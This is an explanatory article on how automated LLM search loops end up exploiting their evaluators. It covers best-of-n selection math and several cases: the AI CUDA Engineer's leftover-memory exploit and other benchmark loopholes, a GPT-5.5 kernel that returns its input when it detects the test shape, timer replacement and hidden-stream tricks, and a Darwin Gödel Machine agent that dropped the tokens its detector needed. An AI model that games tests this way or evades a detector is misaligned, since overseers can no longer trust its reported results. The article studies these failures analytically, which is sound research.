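# How automated prompt and program search finds exploits in its evaluators

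## How a search loop optimizes without any one call trying to cheat

In automated prompt and program search, software calls a large language model hundreds or thousands of times, scores every output automatically and uses the scores to choose what to build on next. Researchers use these search loops to look for faster algorithms, larger mathematical constructions, better instructions for other models and, more recently, whole research papers. The results depend on the evaluator, the part that scores each output, which can be a set of tests, a timer, a simulator or sometimes another language model acting as judge. Evaluators have flaws, and an output that raises its score through a flaw rather than through better work on the task is an exploit. Scoring well this way is called reward hacking.

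A search loop can produce reward hacking without the model trying to cheat in any single request, or call. Every call can be an ordinary attempt to improve a piece of code. If one attempt among thousands happens to exploit a flaw in the evaluator and gets the highest score, the loop keeps it.

### The loop and its parts

A standard exercise in this field is to fit 26 circles into a unit square, without overlap, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A person writes a simple program that produces a legal arrangement, and a script that checks for overlap and adds up the radii. A language model receives the program with a request to improve it and returns an edited version. The script runs that version and records the sum. The best versions so far go into the next prompt, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out.

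```
archive = [(start, evaluate(start))]
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parents   = choose(archive)          # favours high scores
    prompt    = task + parents + feedback
    candidate = model(prompt)            # one call
    score     = evaluate(candidate)
    add (candidate, score) to archive
return the highest-scoring candidate
```

The proposer is the model together with its prompt, and each thing it writes is a candidate. Selection keeps some candidates and drops others based on their scores. Feedback is anything from earlier calls that goes into later prompts, such as scores, error messages, and earlier candidates.

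*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) made the design prominent with FunSearch, which evolved one short function inside a fixed program. It drew about a million samples from a frozen model and found 512 points in eight dimensions with no three in a line, more than in any such set known before. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes FunSearch's successor at Google DeepMind, a system of the same name that edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples, because its models are stronger and its prompts richer. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the loop to natural selection: the model supplies mutations and the evaluator, which the user typically writes, supplies fitness. Google Cloud now markets AlphaEvolve to businesses for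 work such as logistics and molecular simulation.

Candidates can also be prompts. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, ran the same loop on eight tasks, and in two of them the candidate was a written instruction for a second, fixed model. For the summarization task, the score was the overlap between that model's summaries and reference summaries. AI-scientist systems extend the pattern to research ideas. In VirSci, one of the systems listed in the survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), several model agents generate ideas and refine them through rounds of criticism.

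| Part | Evolutionary code search | Prompt optimization | AI-scientist systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | a program | an instruction, a set of examples, stored notes | an idea, an experiment, a paper |
| Proposer | a model that edits code | a model that rewrites instructions | one or more models that plan, run and write up research |
| Evaluator | tests, timers, simulators, exact checks | labels, text-quality metrics, model judges | experimental metrics, model reviewers |
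| Archive | programs with their scores | instructions with their scores | ideas, results and drafts |
| Feedback | scores, error messages, earlier programs | scores, failed cases, written critiques | measurements, reviews |

### What the user wants and what the loop measures

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, writes R for the reward that the user intends and R̂ ("R-hat") for the reward that the evaluator reports. The loop optimizes only R̂. In the circle problem, R is the sum of the radii in a packing with no overlap. But checking scripts often allow for rounding error, and one in common use accepts overlaps of up to a ten-billionth of the square's side. A program that adds half that tolerance to every radius raises R̂ by about a billionth without improving the packing. Even a gain this small can matter, because Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling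 for Test-Time Scaling*, beat the previous published record on this problem by less than a hundred-millionth. They turned the tolerance off before claiming their record.

Wahi treats a step as a sign of over-optimization if average R̂ rises and average R falls. This sign misses exploits that raise R̂ without changing R. In a production system Wahi describes, one prompt edit led the system to adopt a model judge's preferred vocabulary. The judge's pass rate for the system's reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

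Goodhart's law, in its popular form, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point about British monetary policy in the 1970s. The popular form includes no mechanism or rate, but we can write down both for a search loop.

Nobody can measure R directly, so researchers usually estimate it with a held-out test, whose result the loop never uses. Novikov and colleagues used one when AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. They scored candidates in a simulator built on past workloads, tested the resulting rule on recent workloads outside the search, and found after roll-out that it recovered on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources. In this case R̂ and R rose together. Building an evaluator that good takes work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts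 who used AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that best guided the system towards valid solutions.

### Many calls, one winner

Suppose that one call in 1,000 produces an exploit by accident, and that any such exploit outscores every legitimate candidate. A person who reads 50 outputs has about a 5% chance of seeing one. A search that makes 1,000 independent calls has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of producing at least one, and with 3,000 calls the chance is about 95%. Because the search picks the candidate with the highest score, it is likely to return an exploit even though each call has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing one.

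The rate here is a round number to simplify the arithmetic; measured rates depend on the task and the model. The chance of at least one accident depends on the rate multiplied by the number of calls. At FunSearch's million samples, a one-in-a-million accident has the same 63% chance of occurring. Users also repeat whole runs and keep the best, which gives accidents more chances to occur. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* covers 140 runs on the eight-dimensional problem, of which four reached the record.

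Beck and colleagues define the goal of this kind of search as the maximum score over all calls, not the average. This makes sense in mathematics, where one good construction is enough, but it also means that one exploit is enough to produce a high score.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the usual measure of how far picking the top score moves the distribution of outputs. It is the average, over outputs of the new process, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Best-of-n draws n outputs and returns the one with the highest score. Earlier papers gave its divergence as exactly log n − (n−1)/n, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this expression is only an upper bound. The bound is about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 12.8 nats for n = 1,000,000.

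The true divergence can be far below this bound. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, where the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, however many draws one takes. This is because selection can at most raise one output's probability from one half to 1. The bound is nearly exact when each output is so improbable that n draws almost never repeat one, which is presumably true of long programs.

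At 5.9 nats, best-of-n can raise the probability of an exploit from 0.1% to 63%, even though it returns only outputs the model could already have written and multiplies the probability of any output by at most n, here a thousand. Wahi also shows that if the evaluator's error always lies within a band of width M, a divergence of d nats changes the average error by at most M√(d/2). At 5.9 nats this bound is about 1.7M, which rules out nothing because the average error cannot change by more than M anyway.

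### Which scoring errors do harm

An evaluator can be badly wrong without doing harm. If R̂ = R + c for some constant c, the order of the candidates does not change, so a process that selects by rank makes the same choices it would have made with R. (Zhang and colleagues' loop draws parents in proportion to their scores, so a positive constant would weaken its preference for good candidates but not reverse it.) A large error is also harmless if it affects only candidates that the proposer never writes. An error causes trouble only when it varies across the candidates the proposer can reach, by enough to rank worse ones above better ones.

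Wahi illustrates this with an imaginary model that has only five possible outputs, few enough for exact calculation. The commonest, at 50%, is worthless. A good one, with R = 0.9, turns up 16% of the time. The two rarest, at 3.5% and 0.5%, are poor (R = 0.4 and 0.1), but the evaluator gives them the highest scores. Wahi's formula for best-of-n then yields these averages:

| Draws | Average R̂ | Average R |
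|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Up to about eight draws, selection mostly discards the worthless output and finds the good one. After that, it picks out the rare outputs that the evaluator overrates, and a user who watches only the middle column can't tell that anything has changed.

Wahi then moves the error to the most common output, which is still worth nothing but now scores 0.9. The best of two draws then has an average R of 0.18, down from 0.31, even though the distribution has moved by at most 0.19 nats. Distance from the original model is therefore a poor guide to harm. The first evaluator is safe for small n and severely harmful for large n, while the second does damage as soon as two draws are compared.

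Random error can also inflate scores. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, examined loops that design agents for competition mathematics and score each design on three passes through the problems. The loops tended to pick designs that had scored well by luck. The winners' scores dropped over ten passes, and on test problems the designs did worse than a simple majority vote over several answers. This is not reward hacking, because no feature of a winning design exploited anything. The cause is related, though, since the highest scores in any large set of noisy scores tend to be inflated by positive errors.

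### Carrying the winner forward

In all of these calculations, every draw comes from the same model with the same prompt. A search loop also puts the winner into the next prompt, so later calls start from it.

Suppose an exploit needs three particular edits, one after another, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of appearing in a given call. An independent attempt has to make all three at once, which takes about a million attempts on average. A loop that keeps each edit as it appears needs about 100 calls per edit, or around 300 in all. In general, k edits that each have probability p take about k/p calls instead of 1/pᵏ.

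This saving requires every partial edit to raise the score. If the first two edits leave R̂ unchanged, a loop that keeps only improvements drops them, and all three must again arrive together. Beck and colleagues' Hill Sampling keeps only the best program but accepts ties, so it can keep a neutral edit by luck, though it can lose the edit just as easily.

Whether a search loop finds an exploit therefore depends as much on whether partial versions of it raise the score as on the size of the flaw. If a judge gives a little extra credit for each approved phrase, the loop can build the full exploit through a series of small gains. Repeated search has little advantage over luck when a flaw raises the score only for candidates that do several odd things together. When the exploit builds up gradually, each call makes only a small change to the program it receives, so the exploit comes from the whole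 chain of edits rather than from any single call.

How much a loop gains from building on earlier candidates depends on the task. The FunSearch supplement compares the full loop with a version that used only the initial prompt and picked the best of a very large number of programs. On one hard construction, the full loop found the complete solution in two of five runs, and the other version never did. In Novikov and colleagues' own comparison, AlphaEvolve did clearly worse when every call started from the initial program, and one set of changes behind its faster matrix multiplication took 15 successive mutations. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a loop that searches over what a learning agent observes and what earns it reward. On two tasks, the best designs from the loop reached success rates of 97% and 76%, while independent samples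 from the model averaged 2.1% and 0.8%, and even the best of the 30 independent samples fell far short of the loop's best.

Zhang and colleagues report results that fit the arithmetic. Across 15 models, how often a model made small improvements during a run explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as its ability at the start. Strong optimizers made many modest gains and stayed close to what already worked.

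Some evidence suggests that evolutionary search does not always beat independent sampling. Gideoni and colleagues gave each method a budget of $20 on nine mathematical problems, and independent sampling matched or beat the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve on four of them. They could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so the count is rough. Beck and colleagues found that keeping the best program clearly beat repeated sampling on circle packing but made no significant difference on a problem about sets of integers. Perhaps a capable model can sometimes write the whole solution in one attempt, leaving nothing for the search to improve.

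Researchers also disagree on how best to choose the parents. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) reports that hill climbing, which always builds on the current best, improves quickly at first but soon stalls, and that drawing parents at random with a bias towards high scores does better. On one problem, Beck and colleagues tried several ways of keeping more than one parent, and all of them did worse than hill climbing.

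All these experiments measured legitimate success. But the loop acts on R̂ and has no access to R, so the same reasoning applies to an exploit whose parts each raise the score.

### Telling the proposer its score

A search loop can build on its best programs without showing the model any scores. In Hill Sampling, the prompt contains the task and the current best program but not the record of earlier attempts. FunSearch's prompt ranks two earlier programs by labeling the lower-scoring one version 0 and the other version 1, then asks for the next version. AlphaEvolve's prompt includes the scores themselves beside the programs.

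When the loop only selects candidates, the model proposing them may never receive any information about the evaluator, and a flaw in the evaluator shows up only in which candidates survive. When the prompt includes scores, the model can compare two programs, identify what the higher-scoring one has that the other lacks, and extend it. Honest improvement works the same way. Such feedback does not always help. When Beck and colleagues added past rewards, or the previous program's output, to the prompts for an Erdős problem about overlapping functions, results got no better and if anything worse.

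Some loops show the model more than scores. Beck and colleagues placed the checking code at the bottom of every program, where the model could read it. On the problem about sets of integers, they observed reward hacking and added checks to the script, including one that rejects integers too large for safe 64-bit arithmetic. A call could cause an overflow without looking for a flaw in the script. The best known sets for this problem are sparse and spread over enormous ranges, so trying larger integers makes mathematical sense. The score doesn't distinguish a call that tried them for that reason from one that searched the script for weak points, so selection treats both alike.

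### Weights, selection and prompts

Much of the research on reward hacking concerns training, where an algorithm adjusts a model's weights to raise R̂. Search loops usually leave the weights unchanged. Wahi argues that optimization can exploit a flaw in the evaluator whether it acts on weights, selection among outputs, or persistent text such as prompts. If the evaluator overrates length, training makes the model wordier, selection keeps the wordier answers, and a prompt optimizer adds an instruction to elaborate.

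Training, selection and prompt search differ in which behaviours they can reach, how an exploit persists, and how easily a person can find it. Training can make a very rare behaviour common across all inputs, and it stores the result in parameters that people cannot easily read. Selection leaves the model unchanged and can return only what the model already produces, but drawing more samples exposes rarer errors in the evaluator. People can read a prompt and restore an earlier version, but one line can change behaviour a great deal, and an exploit in a shared prompt affects every later input. Limiting the number of edits to a prompt therefore does not guarantee anything about its effects.

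Wahi declines to rank the three methods by danger. If one method can produce everything that another can, its worst possible overestimate is at least as large, but this does not determine which exploits an actual search finds within its budget. In a small circle-packing example from Beck and colleagues, updating the weights raised the average score but lowered the best one, so the more flexible method was worse at finding extremes.

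A search loop selects a program and includes its text in the next prompt, so the best-of-n bound applies only within a round. The bound of 5.9 nats is for one round of 1,000 draws, measured from the model as prompted in that round. The next round starts from a new prompt and therefore a new distribution, and Wahi points out that divergences of this kind do not in general add up across steps. Each round returns only candidates that the model was reasonably likely to write given that round's prompt, but after three rounds the loop can hold a candidate that the original prompt would have produced once in a million calls.

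## The AI CUDA Engineer: false speedups in evolved GPU code

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor, usually as thousands of parallel threads that each compute a few numbers of the result. Researchers mostly write neural networks in PyTorch, a Python library whose operations call kernels that specialists have already tuned. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for writing kernels directly. The work is difficult and a good kernel is valuable. A rough estimate in METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) puts the worldwide savings from optimized kernels at hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more. (METR is a research organization that measures what AI systems can do.)

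Kernels look ideal for a search loop because they can be evaluated without a person or a model judge. The PyTorch version of an operation is the reference. A script called the harness runs the reference and the new kernel on the same random inputs, checks that their outputs agree within a small tolerance, and times both. The score is the speedup, so a kernel that takes a third of the reference's time scores 3x. KernelBench, a benchmark from Stanford, has 250 such tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations, and 50 larger network architectures.

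*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a search loop for these tasks that Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, announced in February 2025. A model first rewrites the PyTorch code as a plain function, then translates it into CUDA, with up to ten attempts per task. When a translation fails to compile or gives wrong numbers, a summary of the error goes into the next prompt. Evolution starts from a translation that passes. In each of ten rounds, a mix of models writes four new kernels. Each prompt shows up to five earlier kernels that passed the correctness check, sorted from slowest to fastest. Finished kernels go into an archive that supplies examples for related tasks.

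With this order, a very fast kernel that passed through a flaw appears last in the list, as the example to improve on.

### The announcement and its correction

Halfacree (2025) reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* that Sakana claimed speedups of 10x to 100x for common PyTorch operations. On the project page, Lange, Prasad and colleagues reported speedups of 381x for instance normalization, which rescales each channel of an image, and 147x for multiplying two lower triangular matrices, which have only zeros above the diagonal.

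Within days, outside users tested the kernels and found that some did not perform the required computation. One user measured a threefold slowdown. By 24 February, Sakana had said in a statement, quoted by Halfacree, that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that avoided the correctness check in a number of cases, and that the system could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologized and promised a revised paper. Its chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that the real gain would be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

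There had been some warning. Halfacree's original article, written before the statement, says Sakana had already thrown out early results because the system reused answers from an earlier PyTorch run. METR had published its own version of KernelBench on 14 February, after removing 45 tasks that failed its quality filters. In the revised paper, Lange, Prasad and colleagues say they kept the tasks unchanged so others could compare results, and that they spot-checked their best kernels. They credit a Twitter user, main_horse, with helping to identify the memory exploit, which they say occurred in "a small percentage of cases", without giving a count.

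The revision lowered some of the claimed speedups. It reports about 4x for instance normalization. For lower triangular multiplication, the evolved kernels in the paper's ablation experiments range from 0.44x, which is slower than PyTorch, to 4.4x. In November 2025, the project page still listed 381x and 147x for these two operations. The median over all 250 tasks, 1.34x, is probably a better guide, because a few absurd scores barely change a median.

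### How a kernel passes without doing the work

Sakana described the memory exploit only briefly, but its description fits a bug that other KernelBench users found. The bug works like this:

1. The harness runs the PyTorch reference, which writes the right answer into a block of GPU memory.
2. When the program no longer needs that block, PyTorch's memory manager marks it as free but does not erase it.
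3. The tested kernel asks for a blank block of the same size for its output and receives the old one, with the right answer still in it.
4. The kernel writes part of the output, or nothing at all.
5. The harness reads the block, finds the right numbers and passes the kernel. The timer has recorded little work or none.

*Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write kernels, reports that a kernel could pass after computing only part of the output, and that running the tested kernel before the reference fixed the problem. *KernelBench v0.1*, by the benchmark's developers at Stanford Scaling Intelligence, lists kernels that do nothing among the common exploits.

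This exploit can arise by mistake. Programmers normally allocate output memory without clearing it, because a correct kernel overwrites every number. If a bug launches too few threads, part of the output stays unwritten, but the faulty kernel still passes this harness's correctness check and runs faster. The more of the output a kernel skips, the more time it saves, so the loop can also reach the full exploit in small steps.

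A kernel can also pass by returning a constant if the test inputs are too narrow. Suppose a task averages a million random numbers between 0 and 1. The average is almost always within about 0.001 of 0.5, so if the harness accepts errors of up to 0.01, a kernel that ignores its input and returns 0.5 will pass. Changing the random seed doesn't help, because every seed gives nearly the same average. The harness would have to draw inputs from different ranges or use a tighter tolerance.

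### The follow-up paper

In September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues re-examined the benchmark in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. A newer version of the loop averaged a speedup of 3.13x on KernelBench's first two levels, but only 1.49x after they excluded tasks with loopholes. Sakana AI now shows this paper's abstract at the address of the original announcement.

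Their filter, which they based on METR's, removes a task for any of five reasons:

- all outputs lie within 0.01 of zero, where rounding error can hide a wrong answer;
- the outputs hardly vary between random seeds;
- the outputs are nearly uniform along some axis;
- the outputs hardly respond to the input;
- the PyTorch reference is inefficient or does redundant work.

According to their tables, close to 90 of the 200 tasks fail at least one of these tests. About 60 fail only the last test, which was judged by a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Much of the drop from 3.13x to 1.49x may come from kernels that did the work properly and beat a weak reference, so the drop does not measure how much of the speedup came from kernels that skipped work.

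Lange, Sun and colleagues print two kernels as examples of cheating, but each returns the right answer for every input to its task. One multiplies a diagonal matrix by a full matrix and scores a 51x speedup. The reference does the whole multiplication, including the zeros, while the kernel scales each row by a single number, a change anyone could also make in PyTorch.

The other scores 124x on a task that chains together a three-dimensional convolution, an average over channels, a softmax and a few smaller steps. A softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. Here the averaging leaves only one number in each list, so its share is always 1 and the final output is the same constant for every input. The kernel writes that constant, with a comment that the value is "always 1.0". The source still contains the loops for the convolution, but nothing uses their result, so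 the compiler can delete them.

That speedup comes from a flaw in the task and is useless to anyone who needs a fast convolution. A kernel that relies on leftover memory is worse, because it fails outside the harness. Either kind can distort an average, since a single score of 124x raises the arithmetic mean of 200 tasks by about 0.6.

The new harness, robust-kbench, tests each kernel with several input sizes, weight initializations and random seeds, accepts errors of at most about 0.00001, and measures time in more than one way. Its tasks come from real networks, and some cover the backward pass, which computes gradients for training. Before a kernel runs on the GPU, three language-model verifiers check it for compilation, memory and numerical errors, with accuracies of 82%, 80% and 73% respectively. They raised the share of valid forward-pass kernels from 55–70% to 80–85%. Lange, Sun and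 colleagues present the verifiers partly as a defence against exploits, but tuned them to find ordinary bugs.

The speedups that remained were much smaller. On Nvidia's H100 processor, eleven of the twelve evolved kernels ran at between 0.9 and 3.9 times the speed of ordinary PyTorch. The twelfth, for layer normalization, ran at 12.5 times the speed of ordinary PyTorch but only 0.18 times the speed of code from PyTorch's own compiler, so a user could get a far faster version by switching the compiler on. The search still timed its candidates at one input size. The layer-normalization kernel and one other lost part of their advantage at other sizes, while a more complex kernel for an image network did not.

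Stanford Scaling Intelligence repaired KernelBench. The team enlarged many tasks that had finished in microseconds, because launching their kernels took much longer than running them. The test of ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, went from 0.013 to about 7 milliseconds. The team also moved softmax steps that had always produced 1, and added a guideline based on hardware limits. An H100 needs at least 0.138 milliseconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in 16-bit precision, so any faster time must be false. The team rejected some of METR's objections and kept some redundant-looking operations because real networks contain them.

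### What the calls were asked to do, and what they did

In the follow-up paper, the translation prompt requires exactly the same operation as the PyTorch code, and the optimization prompt tells the model to make sure the result is correct. Neither of the two printed exploits contains a stated aim to evade the check, and the comment about 1.0 is mathematically correct. The February paper also prints some of the models' design notes for an image network, which describe ordinary techniques, such as merging two operations to reduce memory traffic.

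Selection for speed must have favoured kernels that skipped work, since they passed the check and ran fastest, but it is less clear that selection was needed to produce them. *The AI CUDA Engineer* reports a 59x speedup on the softmax task at the translation stage, before evolution raised it to 84x. On another task, which normalizes numbers and then averages them, translation alone reached 112x. The normalization fixes the average in advance, so this output barely depends on the input either. The models were not prompted for speed during translation. The published figures are the best of eleven combinations of model and method, each with up to ten attempts, so the reporting involved some selection for speed. Still, roughly a hundred attempts at plain translation were enough to find these shortcuts, and the models may just have simplified the algebra.

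The record does not show whether the memory exploit was accidental or deliberate. Sakana's account does not identify the offending kernels, trace their lineages or give the reasoning of the models that wrote them. A model may have written an incomplete kernel by accident, which the loop then kept for its speed, or it may have reasoned that the old answer would still be in memory. Sakana released about 30,000 kernels with their scores, and anyone could rerun them with cleared memory to find the ones that fail. That would give the count missing from the paper, but it would not settle the question of intent, because code with a missing write looks much the same either way.

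### Kernel benchmarks in 2026

Some later exploits are harder to explain as accidents. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) describes a kernel that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote for the ReLU task, where the test inputs all lie between 0 and 1. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the correct output for this test is the input itself. The kernel checks whether its input has the shape used in the test. If so, it returns the input unchanged; otherwise, it runs a proper ReLU. It scored a 374x speedup, the highest in the benchmark.

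*KernelBench-Verified* calls the kernel deliberate reward hacking, arguing that the proper version is there to pass any check that uses other shapes. That inference is reasonable because ReLU does not depend on the shape of its input, so the branch makes sense only to someone who knows how the test generates its numbers. But it is still an inference from code, and it concerns a much newer model than the ones Sakana used.

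*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) used runtime checks and a language model that read the code to flag 589 submissions from kernel-writing agents, or 14.5% of the total.

| Exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Computing in lower precision than the task requires | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replacing the timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Moving work to a queue that the timer ignores | 100 | 2.5% |
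| Saving the answer during the correctness check and replaying it while timed | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other | 29 | 0.7% |

The most common exploit, lowering numerical precision, also looks the most innocent. It is a standard way to speed up a kernel, and it becomes an exploit only when the task requires full precision and the tolerance is too loose to detect the error. Replacing the function that reports elapsed time only lowers the reported time, without speeding up the computation.

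A GPU program can place work on several queues, called streams, so a kernel can appear faster by moving its work off the default stream if the timer waits only for that one. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) explains that such a timer measures little more than the time taken to launch the kernel, and that the correctness check still passes because the work has finished by the time the check runs. Its own tests run each kernel inside a complete language-model serving system and measure how quickly the model's output appears. *CANN Bench* (2026), which covers kernels for Huawei's Ascend processors, gives credit for speed only if it detects the submitted kernel running on the device.

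Similar shortcuts appear when developers train a model on kernel scores instead of using a fixed model to search for kernels. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds from its training runs. In one, the code calls PyTorch's existing operation and passes the result through a custom kernel that only copies it. In another, the code defines a custom kernel but never calls it, which could as easily be unfinished work as an attempt to pass the code off as a real kernel.

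## The Darwin Gödel Machine: an agent that removed the markers its detector needed

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a search loop whose candidates are coding agents that rewrite their own code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which came from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and Sakana AI, the company behind the AI CUDA Engineer. In one experiment, the researchers used the loop to try to stop a model from inventing the results of tests it had never run. The agent with the perfect score had stopped writing the markers that the evaluator needed to detect invented results, and had left the problem unfixed. Unlike Sakana's account of the memory exploit, the paper includes the code change responsible.

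### How the system works

The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for most changes to a practical AI system, so Zhang and colleagues test each change on coding tasks instead. Their main benchmark, SWE-bench, takes real bug reports from Python projects and uses private tests to decide whether a fix works. The starting agent is a frozen model with two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. The loop then runs as follows:

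1. It scores the starting agent and puts it in an archive.
2. It draws parents from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few working children.
3. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads a parent's code and the log of a task it failed, and proposes one general improvement.
4. The parent receives the proposal as a coding task and edits its own code to produce a new agent.
5. The loop scores the new agent on ten tasks, and on more if it does well.
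6. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent.

In step 2, an agent that solves a share α of its tasks and has n working children gets a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n). If two agents have the same number of working children, one that solves half its tasks is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves a fifth.

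An agent can change its tools, its prompts and the order of its steps, but not the model's weights, the instructions to o1, the archive, the rule for choosing parents or the code that computes the score. Because each agent writes its own successors, an edit can also affect how well its descendants make later edits.

After 80 iterations, which took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, the share of SWE-bench tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50%. Much of this gain looks real, because the final agent also far outperformed the starting one when both ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead (59.5% against 19.0%). It also doubled the starting agent's score on Polyglot, a separate benchmark of programming exercises in several languages. Another agent, evolved on Polyglot, transferred less well between models. With either of two Claude models, it beat the starting agent on Polyglot by only about one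 percentage point.

The o1 model's input included SWE-bench's private tests, so its proposals could have revealed answers to the agents. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this.

### Invented test results and their detector

The agents in the SWE-bench runs used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its context grew long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text, although no tool had run. In one example, it made up a log of six passing tests and then explained why a total run time of 0.001 seconds was expected. Sakana AI's web page *The Darwin Gödel Machine* adds that these logs became part of the agent's context, so the agent later treated its code as having passed.

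Sakana describes the invented logs themselves as reward hacking, but a false log could not by itself raise an agent's score, because SWE-bench runs its own tests on the finished code. The false logs were an ordinary fault, though a serious one for anyone relying on the agent.

Zhang and colleagues reran the loop with a new score aimed at this fault. They tested each agent on only three SWE-bench tasks, reasoning that a model that invented tool calls on one task would probably do so on others. On each task, an agent could earn up to one point for a log free of invented tool use. It could earn a second point, for using tools in every call to Claude, only after earning the first. The final score was the average over the three tasks, from 0 to 2.

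The detector relied on special tokens that the agent's code wrote into the log whenever a real tool ran. The evaluator searched for these tokens in the text the model itself had produced. Finding one there meant that the model had imitated a tool call.

This design put half of the detector in code the agent was supposed to edit. Zhang and colleagues hid the functions that searched for the tokens, but the code that wrote the tokens was in the agent's main file. The only protection for the tokens was apparently an instruction not to change them.

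### Nodes 96 and 114

The run lasted 150 iterations and produced two promising agents, which the paper identifies by archive number. Node 96 scored 1.67, the second-highest score, which is the average of two points on two of the tasks and one point on the third. Its ancestors first improved the record of tool calls and then tried several remedies, such as deleting a tool result from the model's text if no tool had run.

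Zhang and colleagues count node 96 as a partial but honest fix. Deleting invented results also deletes the tokens the detector checks for, so this kind of fix would raise the score even if the model kept inventing results as often as before. The fix is still useful because it removes false results before later calls can rely on them.

Node 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications to the starting agent. In simplified form, the second modification did this:

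```
# before: three log entries, each labelled with a special token
log(TOKEN_1, tool name)
log(TOKEN_2, tool input)
log(TOKEN_3, tool result)

# after: one log entry with ordinary labels
log(name, input, result)
```

The new entry contains the same information as the old ones. The comment above it is "Use structured format instead of text markers", and a reviewer unaware of the detector would probably assume the edit was routine cleanup. The model could still invent tool calls, but the detector no longer caught them. Presumably the model had been copying the tokens from earlier entries in its context and now had none to copy. The paper does not explain how the evaluator awarded the second point, for real tool use, without the tokens.

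### Accident or evasion

The best evidence that the agent defeated the detector by accident is that it could not read the search functions, so it had no direct way of knowing that a new log format would stop them from working. Anyone trying to fix invented tool calls would also look at the logging code early on, as node 96's ancestors did. If many of the 150 attempts reworked that code, it isn't surprising that one dropped the tokens, and selection would then have ranked it first. The edit may even have been an honest attempt to stop the invented calls, since a model that imitates text markers might no longer do so once they are gone.

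The agent had instructions to leave the tokens alone, which also indicated that the tokens mattered, though perhaps not why. The comment in the code mentions the text markers, so the model that wrote it knew it was removing them. It may not have done so to escape detection, because models also break instructions through carelessness or because another part of the prompt conflicts with them. Sakana's page describes the change as sabotage and an attempt to cheat, but the printed code is not enough to support that description.

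Zhang and colleagues also report that exploits of this kind occurred more often when they did not hide the detection functions. Selection favours a high score whether or not the agent can read the evaluator, so a real difference in frequency would have to come from what the models wrote after reading it, and would be good evidence that they used that knowledge. But the paper doesn't give counts or the number of runs for this comparison. The finding also concerns agents that could see the functions, which node 114's lineage could not. Using such knowledge doesn't require an intention to cheat either, since programmers often read a failing test and write code to satisfy it.

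Two models probably contributed to the change. The experiment kept the main settings, in which o1 proposes an improvement and Claude implements it. If o1 proposed replacing the markers, Claude may have followed that proposal over the standing instruction. The paper prints the code for node 114 but not the proposal behind it. The proposal could be in the models' output logs from the paper's experiments, which the *Darwin Gödel Machine* code repository links to. If it mentioned avoiding detection, that would be much stronger evidence of intent than anything in the code.

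### What one run can establish

The single case of node 114 is enough to prove that a loop of this kind can produce a top-scoring exploit even when its developers hide the detection functions and forbid the change.

The run provides very little evidence of how often agents remove the markers. If it produced 150 independent agents and exactly one contained the exploit, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would be about 0.02% to 3.7% per agent. But the agents weren't independent, because they descended from one another, and the count of one is also doubtful. Sakana's page says the system removed the markers "in some cases", while the paper documents only node 114. Agents that removed the markers but scored badly for other reasons could easily have gone unnoticed.

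A repeat would cost much less than the main experiment, which tested its best agents on 200 tasks each. Researchers could run the loop several times with the detection functions hidden and several times with them visible, then count every agent that removes the tokens, whatever its score. This would measure how often the models write the exploit separately from how often selection promotes it. Nobody appears to have published such a repeat.

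### Successors and outside checks

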